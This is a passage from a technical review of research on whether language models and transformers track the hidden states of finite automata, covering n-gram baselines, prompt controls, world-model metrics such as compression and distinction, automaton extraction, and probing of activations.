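On the questions that depend on the hidden state, Claude did worse than random guessing. Overall, it scored about five points higher than always answering 0 would, but below the 77.8% that a complete 3-gram table would reach. The small number of examples also kept the 6-gram model well below the best score possible with its window.

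Gupta and colleagues then read 60 of Claude's written explanations. Half led to correct answers, and half to wrong answers on questions that the 6-gram model got right. In about 70% of the explanations, Claude noted that `a` changes nothing, and in about half, that `b` or `c` after a 1 gives 0. These two rules cover exactly the questions in the table's first row. Claude also looked for repeating patterns, but more often of length two than of length three, although the prompt had said that there were three rooms. In a few cases it worked out that two of the rooms were red, but did not use this further. The correct explanations were no better reasoned than the wrong ones, but were more likely to concern easy questions.

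Gupta and colleagues increased the number of examples in the prompt from 30 to 600 for Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B. In the transducer task, the language model overtook the 4-gram and 5-gram models and ended up roughly level with the 6-gram model, but by then a 7-gram model had pulled clearly ahead of the 6-gram. In the sequence completion task, the language model also improved but stayed below the 4-gram model throughout.

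### Telling the model what kind of rule to expect

The basic prompt in the transducer task says only "You are a sequence completion model" and asks for the next element. It does not mention automata, states or verdicts. As a control, Gupta and colleagues gave the five newest commercial models three further prompts. One says that the sequence comes from an unknown but consistent grammar. Another explains that a three-state DFA produced the outputs and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The last is the house with three rooms. These are the transducer scores for four of the models:

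| Prompt | GPT-5 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| basic | 83.6% | 72.8% | 86.9% | 83.7% |
| basic, step by step | 83.6% | 74.7% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| "consistent grammar" | 85.2% | 74.7% | 87.1% | 82.6% |
| three-state DFA, step by step | 96.7% | 86.1% | 76.4% | 67.8% |
| house with three rooms | 96.6% | 92.4% | 82.9% | 82.6% |

GPT-5's score rose from 83.6% to 96.7%, matching brute force. Asking it to reason step by step had made no difference on its own, so the gain came from the description of the machine. o3-mini gained almost 18 points from the house version. Claude and GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models, did not improve substantially, and step-by-step reasoning lowered their scores.

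The description specifies the kind of machine but not its transition table, so GPT-5 still had to work out the transitions and verdicts from the 29 examples and then apply them to the last letter. It did both as well as the exhaustive search, so it could fit a three-state automaton to the examples and run it. Its low score on the basic prompt apparently came from failing to guess that a small automaton produced the sequence, which the exhaustive search doesn't have to guess.

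We can't separate these steps for Claude and GPT-4o, because they did badly both with and without the description. To find out whether they could run the machine, an examiner would have to give them the complete transition table, as Samiei and colleagues did in their test of step-by-step execution.

The controls are also limited evidence about memory, because GPT-5 and o3-mini are reasoning models. They write out their working before they answer, so they can keep the automaton's state in that text instead of in their activations.

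In the sequence completion task, the wording of the description mattered more than the information in it. GPT-5 scored 77.9% with the basic prompt, 87.5% with the house version, and 66.0% when the prompt described a three-state DFA. These scores come from 30 automata and have intervals of at most about seven points on either side, so the 21.5-point difference between the house and DFA descriptions is too large to be chance.

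### What a score below an n-gram can mean

Gupta and colleagues conclude that these models' learning from examples in the prompt is weak and "not competitive with even very primitive forms of learning". The evidence supports this for the models and basic prompts they tested. The 4-gram, 5-gram and 6-gram models beat every language model on both tasks, and all the differences are statistically significant. The n-gram models had no access to the hidden state, so a language model could have matched them without that access.

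They go further and suggest that language models can't generalize to entirely novel language problems. GPT-5's results with the two descriptions count against this, because it reached the ceiling of the transducer task even though the automata in those runs were just as random.

A low score also does not show that a model fails to track states. A model could work out 60% of the automata and track their states without error, but give a constant answer on the other 40%. Its average would be 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 68.9% ≈ 88%, which is about what the best open-weight models scored. A 3-gram model, which keeps no state, scores 87%. The two models' averages are almost the same, but their scores on individual automata would differ greatly, and so would their answers after a long run of a letter that keeps the hidden state ambiguous.

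The case study suggests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was closer to the 3-gram model than to this imaginary tracker, at least on one automaton and with one prompt. For most of the other models, the published averages don't show which of the two each was closer to.

High scores need the same caution, since a language model that overtook the 6-gram model might just be using a longer window.

### Transformers trained on automata

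The weakness Gupta and colleagues found is not a limit of the transformer design. *In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers from scratch on strings from many random automata, then tested them on automata absent from training. Each prompt contained several strings from one automaton, and the model had to continue them.

These automata had more than three states. *ZeroS* (2026), which tests a newer design on the same benchmark, gives ranges of 4 to 12 states, 4 to 18 symbols in the alphabet, and 10 to 20 example strings per prompt. The usual score is the share of predictions that are legal next symbols in the automaton's current state.

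The transformers did much better than recurrent and convolutional networks, including some that had matched them on simpler tests of learning from examples. Gupta and colleagues cite this result to argue that transformers in general can learn automata from a prompt. They call the training data transducer traces, but the strings contain only the automaton's symbols, with no verdicts in between, so the tasks differ in more than the number of states.

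How the transformers succeeded is more important for the question of memory. Akyürek and colleagues found that n-gram models with smoothing, which combine the counts for long and short contexts, closely approximated the transformers' predictions. Inside the networks they found attention heads that look for earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and pick out what came next. When they built such "n-gram heads" into recurrent and convolutional networks, those networks improved as well. The heads even helped with ordinary text, where they reduced the perplexity of models with 340 million parameters by up to 6.7%. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token.)

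A network can do well on twelve-state automata mainly by matching recent symbols. The benchmark's design makes this easier. Each state has between one and four outgoing transitions, so an average automaton has about 20 transitions and 11 symbols. The last symbol therefore narrows the current state to two or three possibilities, and one or two more symbols often identify it. A twelve-state automaton from this benchmark may need less memory than the three-state modulo-3 automaton, because every letter is possible in every state of the modulo-3 automaton.

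### Matching models to algorithms on hidden Markov models

Accuracy measures how often two predictors are right, but not whether they work in the same way. Two studies by a Cornell University group compare language models with a range of known algorithms on hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state changes at random from one step to the next, and each state produces visible symbols with fixed probabilities. The modulo-3 transducer with random letters is a special case if the hidden state is defined as the remainder together with the latest letter.

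Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested models from the Qwen and Llama families in 234 settings with 2 to 64 hidden states. They gave the models prompts of up to 2,048 symbols, without further training. In many settings, the language models were nearly as accurate as a reference algorithm that has the true probabilities. The language models also learned faster and more reliably than n-gram models up to n = 4 and than Baum-Welch, the standard method of fitting a hidden Markov model to data.

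This looks like the opposite of what Gupta and colleagues found. Prompt length probably explains part of the difference, since Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B also caught up with the 6-gram model once it had 600 examples. The n-gram baselines were also shorter.

The result is weaker evidence of memory than it appears because of mixing, the gradual fading of an old state's influence. Each step multiplies that influence by about λ₂, a number between 0 and 1. After ten steps, about a thousandth of the influence remains if λ₂ = 0.5, and about 90% if λ₂ = 0.99. The language models reached the reference accuracy reliably when mixing was fast and the process was not too random. But when mixing was fast, a predictor that had the true probabilities and only the latest symbol did almost as well as one with the whole history. When mixing was slow and a long memory would be useful, the language models took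 much longer to approach the reference accuracy, and sometimes failed to.

Dai and colleagues also found that the number of hidden states did not affect how quickly the models learned when the randomness of the process stayed the same. This is further evidence against treating the state count as a general measure of difficulty.

In their follow-up, *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) examine which algorithm the language models resemble. They test 12 open-weight models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in 75 settings that each have four hidden states. In the settings with only two visible symbols, some states have to look alike, as in a three-state DFA.

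The researchers used the Hellinger distance to compare whole probability distributions rather than only the most likely next symbol. For distributions p and q, this distance is the square root of 1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose a language model gives two symbols probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and an algorithm gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both predict the same symbol, so they will have the same accuracy, but the distance between their distributions is about 0.26.

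The candidates included two kinds of n-gram predictor. A linear one scores each symbol in the window according to its position and adds the scores. A non-linear one has a score for each complete window. The difference matters in the modulo-3 task, where the next verdict is 1 after `0b0b` and `1c0b`, but 0 after `1b0b` and `0c0b`. Taken together, the first two windows contain the same symbols in the same positions as the last two, so a linear predictor gives both pairs the same total score. It therefore cannot put the first two windows above a threshold and the last two below it.

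Another candidate, the spectral method, counts single symbols, pairs and triples in the prompt, then uses the counts to build a rule for updating a running summary of the past. Of the candidates that remained plausible, only this one carries something like a state from step to step.

No single candidate matched the language models in every setting and at every prompt length. The comparison rules out Baum-Welch, which did well on short prompts, while the language models improved gradually. The two n-gram classes and the spectral method remain possible. The comparison therefore does not settle whether the language models keep a running summary or use a window, and they may do different things in different settings.

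Dai and colleagues got a clearer answer for a tiny transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model with three states. One layer with one attention head was enough. Its attention fell mostly on a few recent symbols, and its mapping from activations to predictions closely matched the best linear predictor for a window of eight symbols. Lengthening the window improved the match only up to about six symbols. As far as the researchers could tell, the transformer had learned the process without keeping track of the hidden state.

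### Tests of newer models

Gupta and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a rerun of their test on models released in 2026, and newer models may do better with the basic prompt.

Several recent studies address related but different questions. Shelat and colleagues had models write automata from descriptions, and *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives the rules of each update, so neither tests whether a model can infer an automaton from examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses examples, but they come from context-free grammars, and its 18 open models have at most 13 billion parameters.

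The closest work is *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, among others. In its first experiments, two simulated players play rock-paper-scissors. Some players choose at random with fixed probabilities, while others follow a rule such as "copy the opponent's last move". The language model receives the record of the game and a list of possible strategies, and must identify which ones the players are using.

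A simple statistical method identified every strategy correctly from 100 rounds. The language models made mistakes, and most did worse when the record grew to 1,000 rounds. In contrast, more examples helped Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B on three-state automata, though that task was to predict the next symbol rather than name a strategy.

Wang and colleagues also separated inferring a rule from running it. They gave each model the true history of a game and asked only for the next move. The second column of scores includes only the games in which the model had named the player correctly.

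| Model | All games | Player correctly named |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, chat mode | 52.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning mode | 93.3% | 97.2% |

The rules in this part depend only on the opponent's last move, so a model that has identified the player needs to remember only one round. GPT-5 still got about one move in ten wrong, and GPT-5-mini three in ten, so inferring the rule was not their only difficulty.

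The last experiment used random strings of A, B and C in which the probabilities of each symbol depended on the previous one, two, four or eight symbols. The language models had to continue the string. Most used the context to some extent when up to four symbols mattered, but much less when eight did. The performance of an n-gram estimator given the same prompt dropped less. Longer prompts did not reliably help the language models, and neither did telling them the rule with all its probabilities.

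Three symbols give 3⁸ = 6,561 possible contexts of length eight, but the longest prompts had only 2,048 symbols. Most contexts therefore cannot have occurred in a prompt, which makes the model's failure to infer the rule less surprising. Its failure when the prompt included the rule is more informative, though it then had to find the right entry for each new symbol in a table that may have been very long. The relevant symbols were also visible at every step, so the experiment tests the use of a long window rather than memory for a hidden state.

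## Testing whether histories are grouped by state

A model can get a high average score by using a long window, and a model with a low average may still track some automata perfectly. A more direct test, which needs only the model's outputs, is to add the same suffix to two histories and compare the model's answers. If the histories lead to the same state, the answers should agree for every suffix, and if they lead to different states, the answers should differ for a suffix that distinguishes those states.

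### Three histories for the modulo-3 automaton

Three strings of six letters are enough to show how the test works:

| History | Prompt with verdicts | State | Correct verdict after a further c |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaaaab | `a1a1a1a1a1b0` | r1 | 1 |
| baaaaa | `b0a0a0a0a0a0` | r1 | 1 |
| caaaaa | `c0a0a0a0a0a0` | r2 | 0 |

The prompts for aaaaab and baaaaa look quite different, but both histories lead to r1. The prompts for baaaaa and caaaaa have the same last 11 tokens, but the histories lead to different states. The suffix has to be b or c, because adding another a gives a verdict of 0 in all three cases.

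With the suffix c, a model can answer each pair of histories in four ways:

| Model's two answers | aaaaab and baaaaa (same state) | baaaaa and caaaaa (different states) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | correct | treats two states as one |
| 0 and 0 | consistent, but wrong both times | treats two states as one |
| 1 and 0 | treats one state as two | correct |
| 0 and 1 | treats one state as two | separates the histories, but wrong both times |

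An n-gram model with unlimited data and n between 5 and 13 answers aaaaabc correctly, because `1b0` shows that the automaton is in r1. But its windows for baaaaac and caaaaac are identical, so it gives both the same answer. If that answer is 1, the model correctly groups aaaaab with baaaaa but fails to separate baaaaa from caaaaa. If it is 0, the model gets both pairs wrong.

A 3-gram model uses only `0c` in all three cases, so it gives the same answer each time. It treats the two r1 histories alike, but it would do the same with any two histories that end in 0, so it would do well on a test that used only same-state pairs. A model with the opposite fault, one that memorized every string separately, could do well on a test that used only different-state pairs. It could distinguish baaaaa from caaaaa without ever grouping baaaaa with aaaaab.

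One pair proves little, because a model that guesses gets both answers right a quarter of the time. The examiner needs many pairs of different lengths, and should use the suffix b as well as c. The suffix b reverses the correct answers to 0, 0 and 1, so favoring one answer doesn't help the model.

### The boundary between two states

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. In their automata, a continuation is either legal or leads to the dead state. The models they test output probabilities, so the method counts a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, which is 0.01 in their main results.

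Let L(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and L_m(s) the set that the model accepts after history s. The boundary B(q₁, q₂) is the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but not legal from q₂, and whose shorter beginnings are all legal from both. Each one separates the two states only at its last symbol. The model's boundary B_m(s₁, s₂) is defined the same way, with "accepted after s₁" and "accepted after s₂" in place of "legal from q₁" and "legal from q₂".

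For example, one automaton counts the a's since the last b and allows b only when the count is 2, 5, 8 and so on. The suffixes that are legal from a count of 1 but not from a count of 0 include ab, aaaab and aaaaaaab. The list is infinite, so the examiner has to set a maximum length. With a maximum of five letters, the boundary is ab and aaaab.

Two scores compare the true boundary with the model's, where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second":

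boundary recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (L_m(s₁) \ L_m(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

boundary precision = |B_m(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |B_m(s₁, s₂)|

Recall is the share of true distinguishing suffixes that also separate the histories for the model. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing suffixes that are genuine. Suppose we compare aaba, which leads to a count of 1, with aab, which leads to 0. The model correctly accepts ab only after aaba, but it accepts aaaab after both. It also wrongly accepts b after aaba, though it rejects b after aab. Recall is 1/2, because ab separates the histories for the model and aaaab does not. Precision is also 1/2, because only ab is genuine of the two suffixes in the model's boundary, ab and b.

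For the distinction metrics, Vafa and colleagues draw random pairs of different states and average precision and recall over the pairs. For the compression metric, they draw two histories that lead to the same state. The true boundary is then empty, so recall is undefined, and precision is 1 if the model's boundary is also empty and 0 otherwise.

To estimate compression, the test samples 30 continuations from the model after one history in a pair and checks whether the model also accepts them after the other. A single disagreement gives the pair a score of 0, so even if only 2.3% of continuations failed, independently of each other, about half of all pairs would score 0.

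### Why legal moves prove little

Cumulative Connect-4, a disk-stacking game in which random moves are almost always legal, shows why Vafa and colleagues compare long suffixes. If a board has 1,000 rows and no column holds more than 100 disks, every sequence of 900 moves is legal. No suffix of 900 moves or fewer can distinguish two such boards, so checking whether the model's next hundred moves are legal can't show whether it tracks the position.

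Boundary recall does not have this weakness, because it is computed only from suffixes that separate the two boards. The random player accepts the same continuations after every history, so its recall is 0 for every pair of different boards and its compression precision is 1. High compression precision is therefore evidence that a model groups histories by state only if distinction is also high.

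### Taxi routes

In the main experiment, from 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers of the GPT-2 design on routes through Manhattan. Each training string gives a starting point and a destination, then the turns. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. The researchers made three training sets: 2.9 million shortest routes, 31 million routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and 91 million random walks.

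| Training routes | Legal next turn | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| shortest with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The state probe is a simple classifier that predicts the current intersection from the model's activations. All three models score very well on this probe and on the legality of their next turns. The model trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest route 97% of the time, but it usually failed to treat histories that lead to the same intersection as equivalent, and it usually failed to distinguish histories that lead to different ones.

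The random-walk model separated states almost perfectly but failed compression for half of them. Its compression score depended heavily on suffix length, and was 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn.

The researchers also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their program started from the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The resulting maps contained impossible streets, such as one labeled northwest that runs east. When the researchers instead added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the random-walk model's errors, the map was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's errors were not random.

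### Detours

A detour test checks whether these faults affect the model's performance when it is used to generate routes. As the model generates a route, the examiner sometimes replaces its chosen turn with another legal turn, and the model has to continue to the destination from there. Vafa and colleagues made sure that the destination could always still be reached.

The model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours. This fell to 69% with random detours at 1% of turns, and to 8% at 10% of turns. The model trained on random walks produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced with random legal ones, and 74% when three-quarters were. The 74% fell to 51% when each replacement was instead the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

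The three models rank in the same order as on compression, with the one trained on simulated traffic last. But a model trained only on shortest routes has seen almost no routes that wander, so its failure after a detour may come as much from unfamiliar input as from a faulty map.

### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues found a sharper contrast between two existing transformers trained on the board game Othello, one on tournament games and the other on synthetic games. Earlier tests had rated the two about equal.

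| Training games | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tournament | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

Part of the gap in distinction may arise because models learn to avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones. A model trained on tournament games may give a legal but terrible move a very low probability, and the threshold then counts the move as rejected. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) make this point about chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, noting that training on strong games does not teach a model to tell illegal moves from bad ones. The same applies to legal turns that lead away from a taxi's destination. This explains poor compression less well, since a bad move is equally bad whichever history led to the position.

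The test for large language models was a puzzle about three people in three seats. A state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far, and a new statement is legal if it leaves at least one arrangement possible. The researchers gave each model two sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, then asked whether a further statement was possible.

GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements determined the whole arrangement, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56. Qwen 1.5 110B has the best compression score in the published table, 0.53, although the accompanying text says no model exceeded 40%.

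Each pair was tested on only five further statements, and again one disagreement was enough to fail it. If GPT-4's errors were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that it disagreed with itself on about 27% of statements. The models could reason in writing, so a lack of room for notes does not explain this inconsistency. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

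### How much depends on the threshold

A language model gives nearly every token some probability, so the examiner has to decide where rejection begins. Vafa and colleagues repeated the taxi tests with other thresholds, on smaller samples. These are the scores of the random-walk model:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
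| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

A high threshold may fall between the slightly different probabilities that the model gives a legal turn after two histories, which worsens compression. A very low threshold counts illegal turns with probabilities of a few in a million as accepted, so the model no longer separates the states.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that no threshold makes any of their models coherent. That is fair for the model trained on shortest routes, whose distinction recall never rose above 0.29, but too harsh for the random-walk model. At a threshold of 0.0001, all three of the random-walk model's scores are at least 0.79. Its main reported compression score, 0.50, is due in large part to the choice of 0.01 as the threshold.

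Training can also shift the balance between the metrics. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) applied the taxi tests to new training methods. Bringing together histories with the same future slightly lowered distinction precision. A further change to the training raised compression without this drop.

Balogh and Jelasity criticize the threshold as ad hoc and propose a test without one. They call a model sound if its single preferred move is legal after every legal history. To disprove soundness, an opponent plays legal chess moves against the model and tries to provoke an illegal reply. They trained 24 chess models and found that none was sound.

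How often a model made illegal moves depended heavily on its opponent. One model trained on ten million random games made an illegal reply in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves to which the model assigned the highest probability. This rose to 67% when the opponent moved at random, and to 97% when the opponent chose whichever move made an illegal reply most probable.

A single illegal move shows that a model is unsound, so the test needs no arbitrary threshold, but a model can be sound without grouping histories by state. In the automaton that allows *b* only at certain counts, *a* is always legal, so a model that always answers *a* is sound even though it doesn't count anything. Passing a soundness test is therefore not evidence of memory, although such tests can reveal faults that don't appear in ordinary play.

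### What a failed comparison can mean

A more serious objection concerns the compression metric itself. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) tested the random-walk taxi model on 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection with the same destination. They could read the correct intersection from the model's activations for both routes in every pair, yet 94 of the pairs failed the compression test.

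The problem arose later, while the model was processing the suffix. Long suffixes took it into situations that its training had hardly covered, such as being far from the destination after 60 or more moves. In those situations, its internal signal for the current position weakened, signals for other intersections interfered with it, and the model assigned less probability to legal turns.

To check this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues kept the same routes and moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the suffixes. Compression fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although both routes still gave the correct intersection in 99.8% of cases. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, compression rose from 0.524 to 0.691 and success in the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

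A failed pair therefore shows only that the model's answers differed at some point along the suffix, not that the model had assigned the two histories to different states. The practical conclusion of Vafa and colleagues still holds, because a model that loses its way after 60 turns is unreliable even if its map is perfect. But their claim that the random-walk model has no coherent map does not follow from that model's compression score.

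Compression falls as suffixes get longer. Vafa and colleagues take this to mean that short suffixes miss real faults, while Beckmann and colleagues take it to mean that long suffixes create new ones. Both can happen. Reporting compression separately for each suffix length, and using suffixes no longer than needed to tell the states apart, can limit the confusion. In the taxi test, continuations of five turns were enough to measure distinction. For a three-state automaton, one letter is enough, which gives the model little opportunity to make errors along the suffix.

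Another way around the problem is to compare activations directly, without suffixes. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) defines compression as the overlap between the sets of active neurons after two histories with the same state. If each history activates 40 neurons and they share 30, then 50 neurons are active in at least one history, and the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6. Distinction is 1 minus the overlap for two histories with different states. These scores have the same names as the earlier ones but measure something different, since two histories can activate different neurons and still lead to the same answers.

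### Building the whole automaton from answers

Comparing pairs of histories tests a sample of the states. An algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 uses the same comparisons to build a complete automaton. It relies on a teacher who answers two kinds of query. The teacher answers a membership query by giving the verdict on one string. An equivalence query contains a proposed automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or gives a counterexample, a string for which the automaton gives the wrong verdict.

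The learner keeps a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each cell contains the verdict on the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes with identical rows count as one state until a new suffix separates them. For the modulo-3 automaton, the learning goes like this:

1. The table starts with the empty prefix and the empty suffix. The empty string has verdict 1. The learner tries each letter: a also gives 1, but b and c give 0, so the learner adds b as the prefix of a second state. The strings ba, bb and bc give 0, 0 and 1, which adds nothing new.
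2. The learner proposes an automaton with two states. Both b and c lead from the accepting state to the rejecting one. From there a and b change nothing, and c leads back. The teacher replies with the counterexample cc, which the proposed automaton accepts although the digits add up to 4.
3. The proposed automaton treats c like b. But bc has verdict 1 and cc has verdict 0, so the suffix c distinguishes them. The learner adds c both as a suffix and as the prefix of a third state.

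The finished table has two columns of verdicts:

| Prefix | Verdict | Verdict after adding c | Other prefixes with the same row | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | a, bc, cb | r0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | ba, cc | r1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | bb, ca | r2 |

The learner can now read the transitions from the table. For example, cb has the same row as the empty prefix, so b takes r2 to r0. The learner proposes this automaton, and the teacher agrees. In total, the learner needed one counterexample and verdicts on 17 different strings.

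Identical rows are a form of compression and different rows are a form of distinction, but here the rows cover every state and every letter. A model that confused r2 with r1 would implement the two-state automaton in step 2.

### Extracting automata from trained networks

If a trained network replaces the teacher, the algorithm recovers an automaton for the network's behaviour instead of the intended one. Membership queries are easy because the network just classifies the string, but equivalence queries are hard because nobody can check a network on every string.

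Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, found a practical substitute. They divide the space of the network's activations into regions and treat each region as a state of a second, rough automaton. When this automaton and the learner's disagree on a string, they run the network on it to get the correct verdict. If the learner's automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample for the learner. If the rough automaton is wrong, they divide a region further. They use the activations only to guide the search for counterexamples.

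They first tried the method on the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small languages over 0 and 1. The sixth is the modulo-3 rule with two letters, where 0 adds 1 to the total and 1 subtracts 1. The method extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds in every case. In 36 of 54 further experiments with random automata, it recovered exactly the intended language.

Extraction also exposed faults that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognize simple email addresses, made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Extraction soon revealed that the network accepted `25.net`, which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The last automaton extracted from the network had 134 states and was almost useless as a description of the network, which had apparently learned something far more complicated than the rule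 for email addresses.

Language models generate strings instead of classifying them, so learning an automaton from one requires a different kind of teacher. In *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade, 2026), the learner takes strings generated by the model and records, at each position, which symbols the model allows next and whether the string may end there. A rule such as "keep the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 90%" determines which symbols are allowed. If the learner's automaton forbids a symbol that the model allows, the learner has the model continue the string from that symbol and uses the result as a counterexample.

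Bhattamishra and colleagues trained a transformer on strings with an odd number of 1s, a rule that needs two states. All 1,000 strings that the model generated followed the rule, but the automaton extracted from the model had 26 states. The researchers used this automaton to find errors in the model, which accepted a string with two 1s separated by nine 0s and rejected a string with a single 1 followed by ten 0s. A 0 doesn't change the parity of the number of 1s, so the model seems to have lost the parity over a long run of 0s. The model was wrong on 987 of 1,000 strings on which the extracted automaton disagreed with the rule.

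They also tested two of Meta's language models, which read text byte by byte and have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The prompt described a language and gave examples. The number of states in the correct automaton includes the dead state:

| Language | Correct automaton | From the 1B model | From the 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| `10` repeated | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| no `000` | 4 | 7 | 35 |
| 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s | 5 | 61 | 128 |
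| odd number of 1s | 2 | 31 | 39 |
| brackets nested at most four deep | 6 | 53 | 99 |

The extracted automata described the models well. On new strings, they predicted every allowed symbol at every position in at least 94% of cases. The method failed for a language with two types of bracket, where the learner had not found a consistent automaton even after reaching more than 1,000 states.

The result again depends on the threshold. For the 1B model and repeated `10`, the extracted automaton disagreed with the rule on two strings at a 90% threshold and on more than 500 at 95%.

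### When the number of states is wrong

If the extracted automaton has more states than the correct one, the model distinguishes histories that it should group together. The learner adds a state only after finding a suffix that separates it from the others, so the model's behaviour requires at least as many states as the learner found. Differences in the activations that never affect an answer do not add states.

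However, the number of extra states is a poor measure of how wrong a model is. The 7B model needed more states than the 1B model for four of the five languages, yet it was more accurate. For nested brackets, the correct automaton predicted everything the 7B model allowed in 73% of strings, compared with 23% for the 1B model. Some of the 7B model's extra states came from excluding valid strings. For example, it excluded `00000` from the language of 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, although any of the four runs may be empty.

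An extracted automaton may have too few states because the model merges states, as in the two-state automaton that does not distinguish r1 from r2, or because the search ended before it found the right counterexample. Weiss and colleagues report one extraction that stopped at two states even though the resulting automaton described the network badly. In the parity experiment of Bhattamishra and colleagues, extraction with 10 or 100 generated strings always produced the correct two-state automaton, and the extra states appeared only with 1,000 strings.

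Testing the network on a single string can often show which explanation is right. If an automaton with two states and one with three accept different languages, they give different answers on some string of at most three letters. For the two-state automaton in the worked example, cc is such a string. If the network accepts cc, it makes the same mistake as the extracted automaton. If it rejects cc, the extraction was incomplete, and the learner can continue with cc as a counterexample.

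Even an exact match does not prove that the network is correct. The network that Weiss and colleagues trained on the modulo-3 grammar scored 99.94% on its check set, so it got at least one string wrong. The extraction still produced the correct three-state automaton because the search found none of the network's errors.

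## Looking for the state inside the network

Comparing a model's answers shows which histories it treats alike, but not how. A researcher who can see the model's activations can also check whether they contain the automaton's state and whether the model uses it. Activations can contain the state without the model using it. In the taxi experiment of Vafa and colleagues, a simple classifier could usually identify the current intersection from the activations of a model that did badly on the compression and distinction tests.

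### Training a probe

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the automaton's state from a network's activations. For the modulo-3 automaton, it has one list of weights for each state (r0, r1 and r2). For each state, it multiplies every activation by the corresponding weight and adds up the results, then it predicts the state with the highest total. The researcher fits these weights on one set of strings, without changing the network, and measures the probe's accuracy on another set.

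Each string must belong entirely to one set or the other, because neighbouring positions in a string have nearly the same history. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with the same problem in models' written reasoning by dividing the questions into five groups and testing each group with a probe trained on the other four.

A high probe score may come from the probe or the input rather than from anything the network has learned. One control is to train the same kind of probe on an untrained network with the same design. Its random weights mix the input tokens, so its activations contain some information about the string. Only the improvement over this baseline can result from training.

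Another control is to shuffle the labels, so that each string gets the state of some other string. Accuracy on new strings should fall to chance. If it doesn't, the test strings probably overlap with the training strings. A stricter version uses random labels that stay the same in training and testing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks of this kind for words, where each word has a random label that a probe can learn only by memorizing the word. For the automaton, we could assign a random remainder to each of the 27 possible three-letter endings. A probe that predicts these random labels as accurately as the true ones may be memorizing endings.

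### Probing only the aliased states

A probe that passes these controls may still be decoding only the verdict. In the transducer task, the verdict is a token in the prompt, so the activations almost certainly contain it. A verdict of 1 identifies r0, and after a 0 the probe can guess between r1 and r2. On long random strings, a probe that uses only the verdict can therefore reach an accuracy of 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, which is twice the chance level.

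The most important control is therefore to test the probe only on the aliased states r1 and r2, in equal numbers. Even then, the last few tokens often reveal the state. The automaton is always in r2 after `0b0` and in r1 after `1b0`, so the examiner should also use histories that end in a run of a's longer than any window the network might be using. The table gives the best accuracy a probe could reach if the activations contained only the information in the first column.

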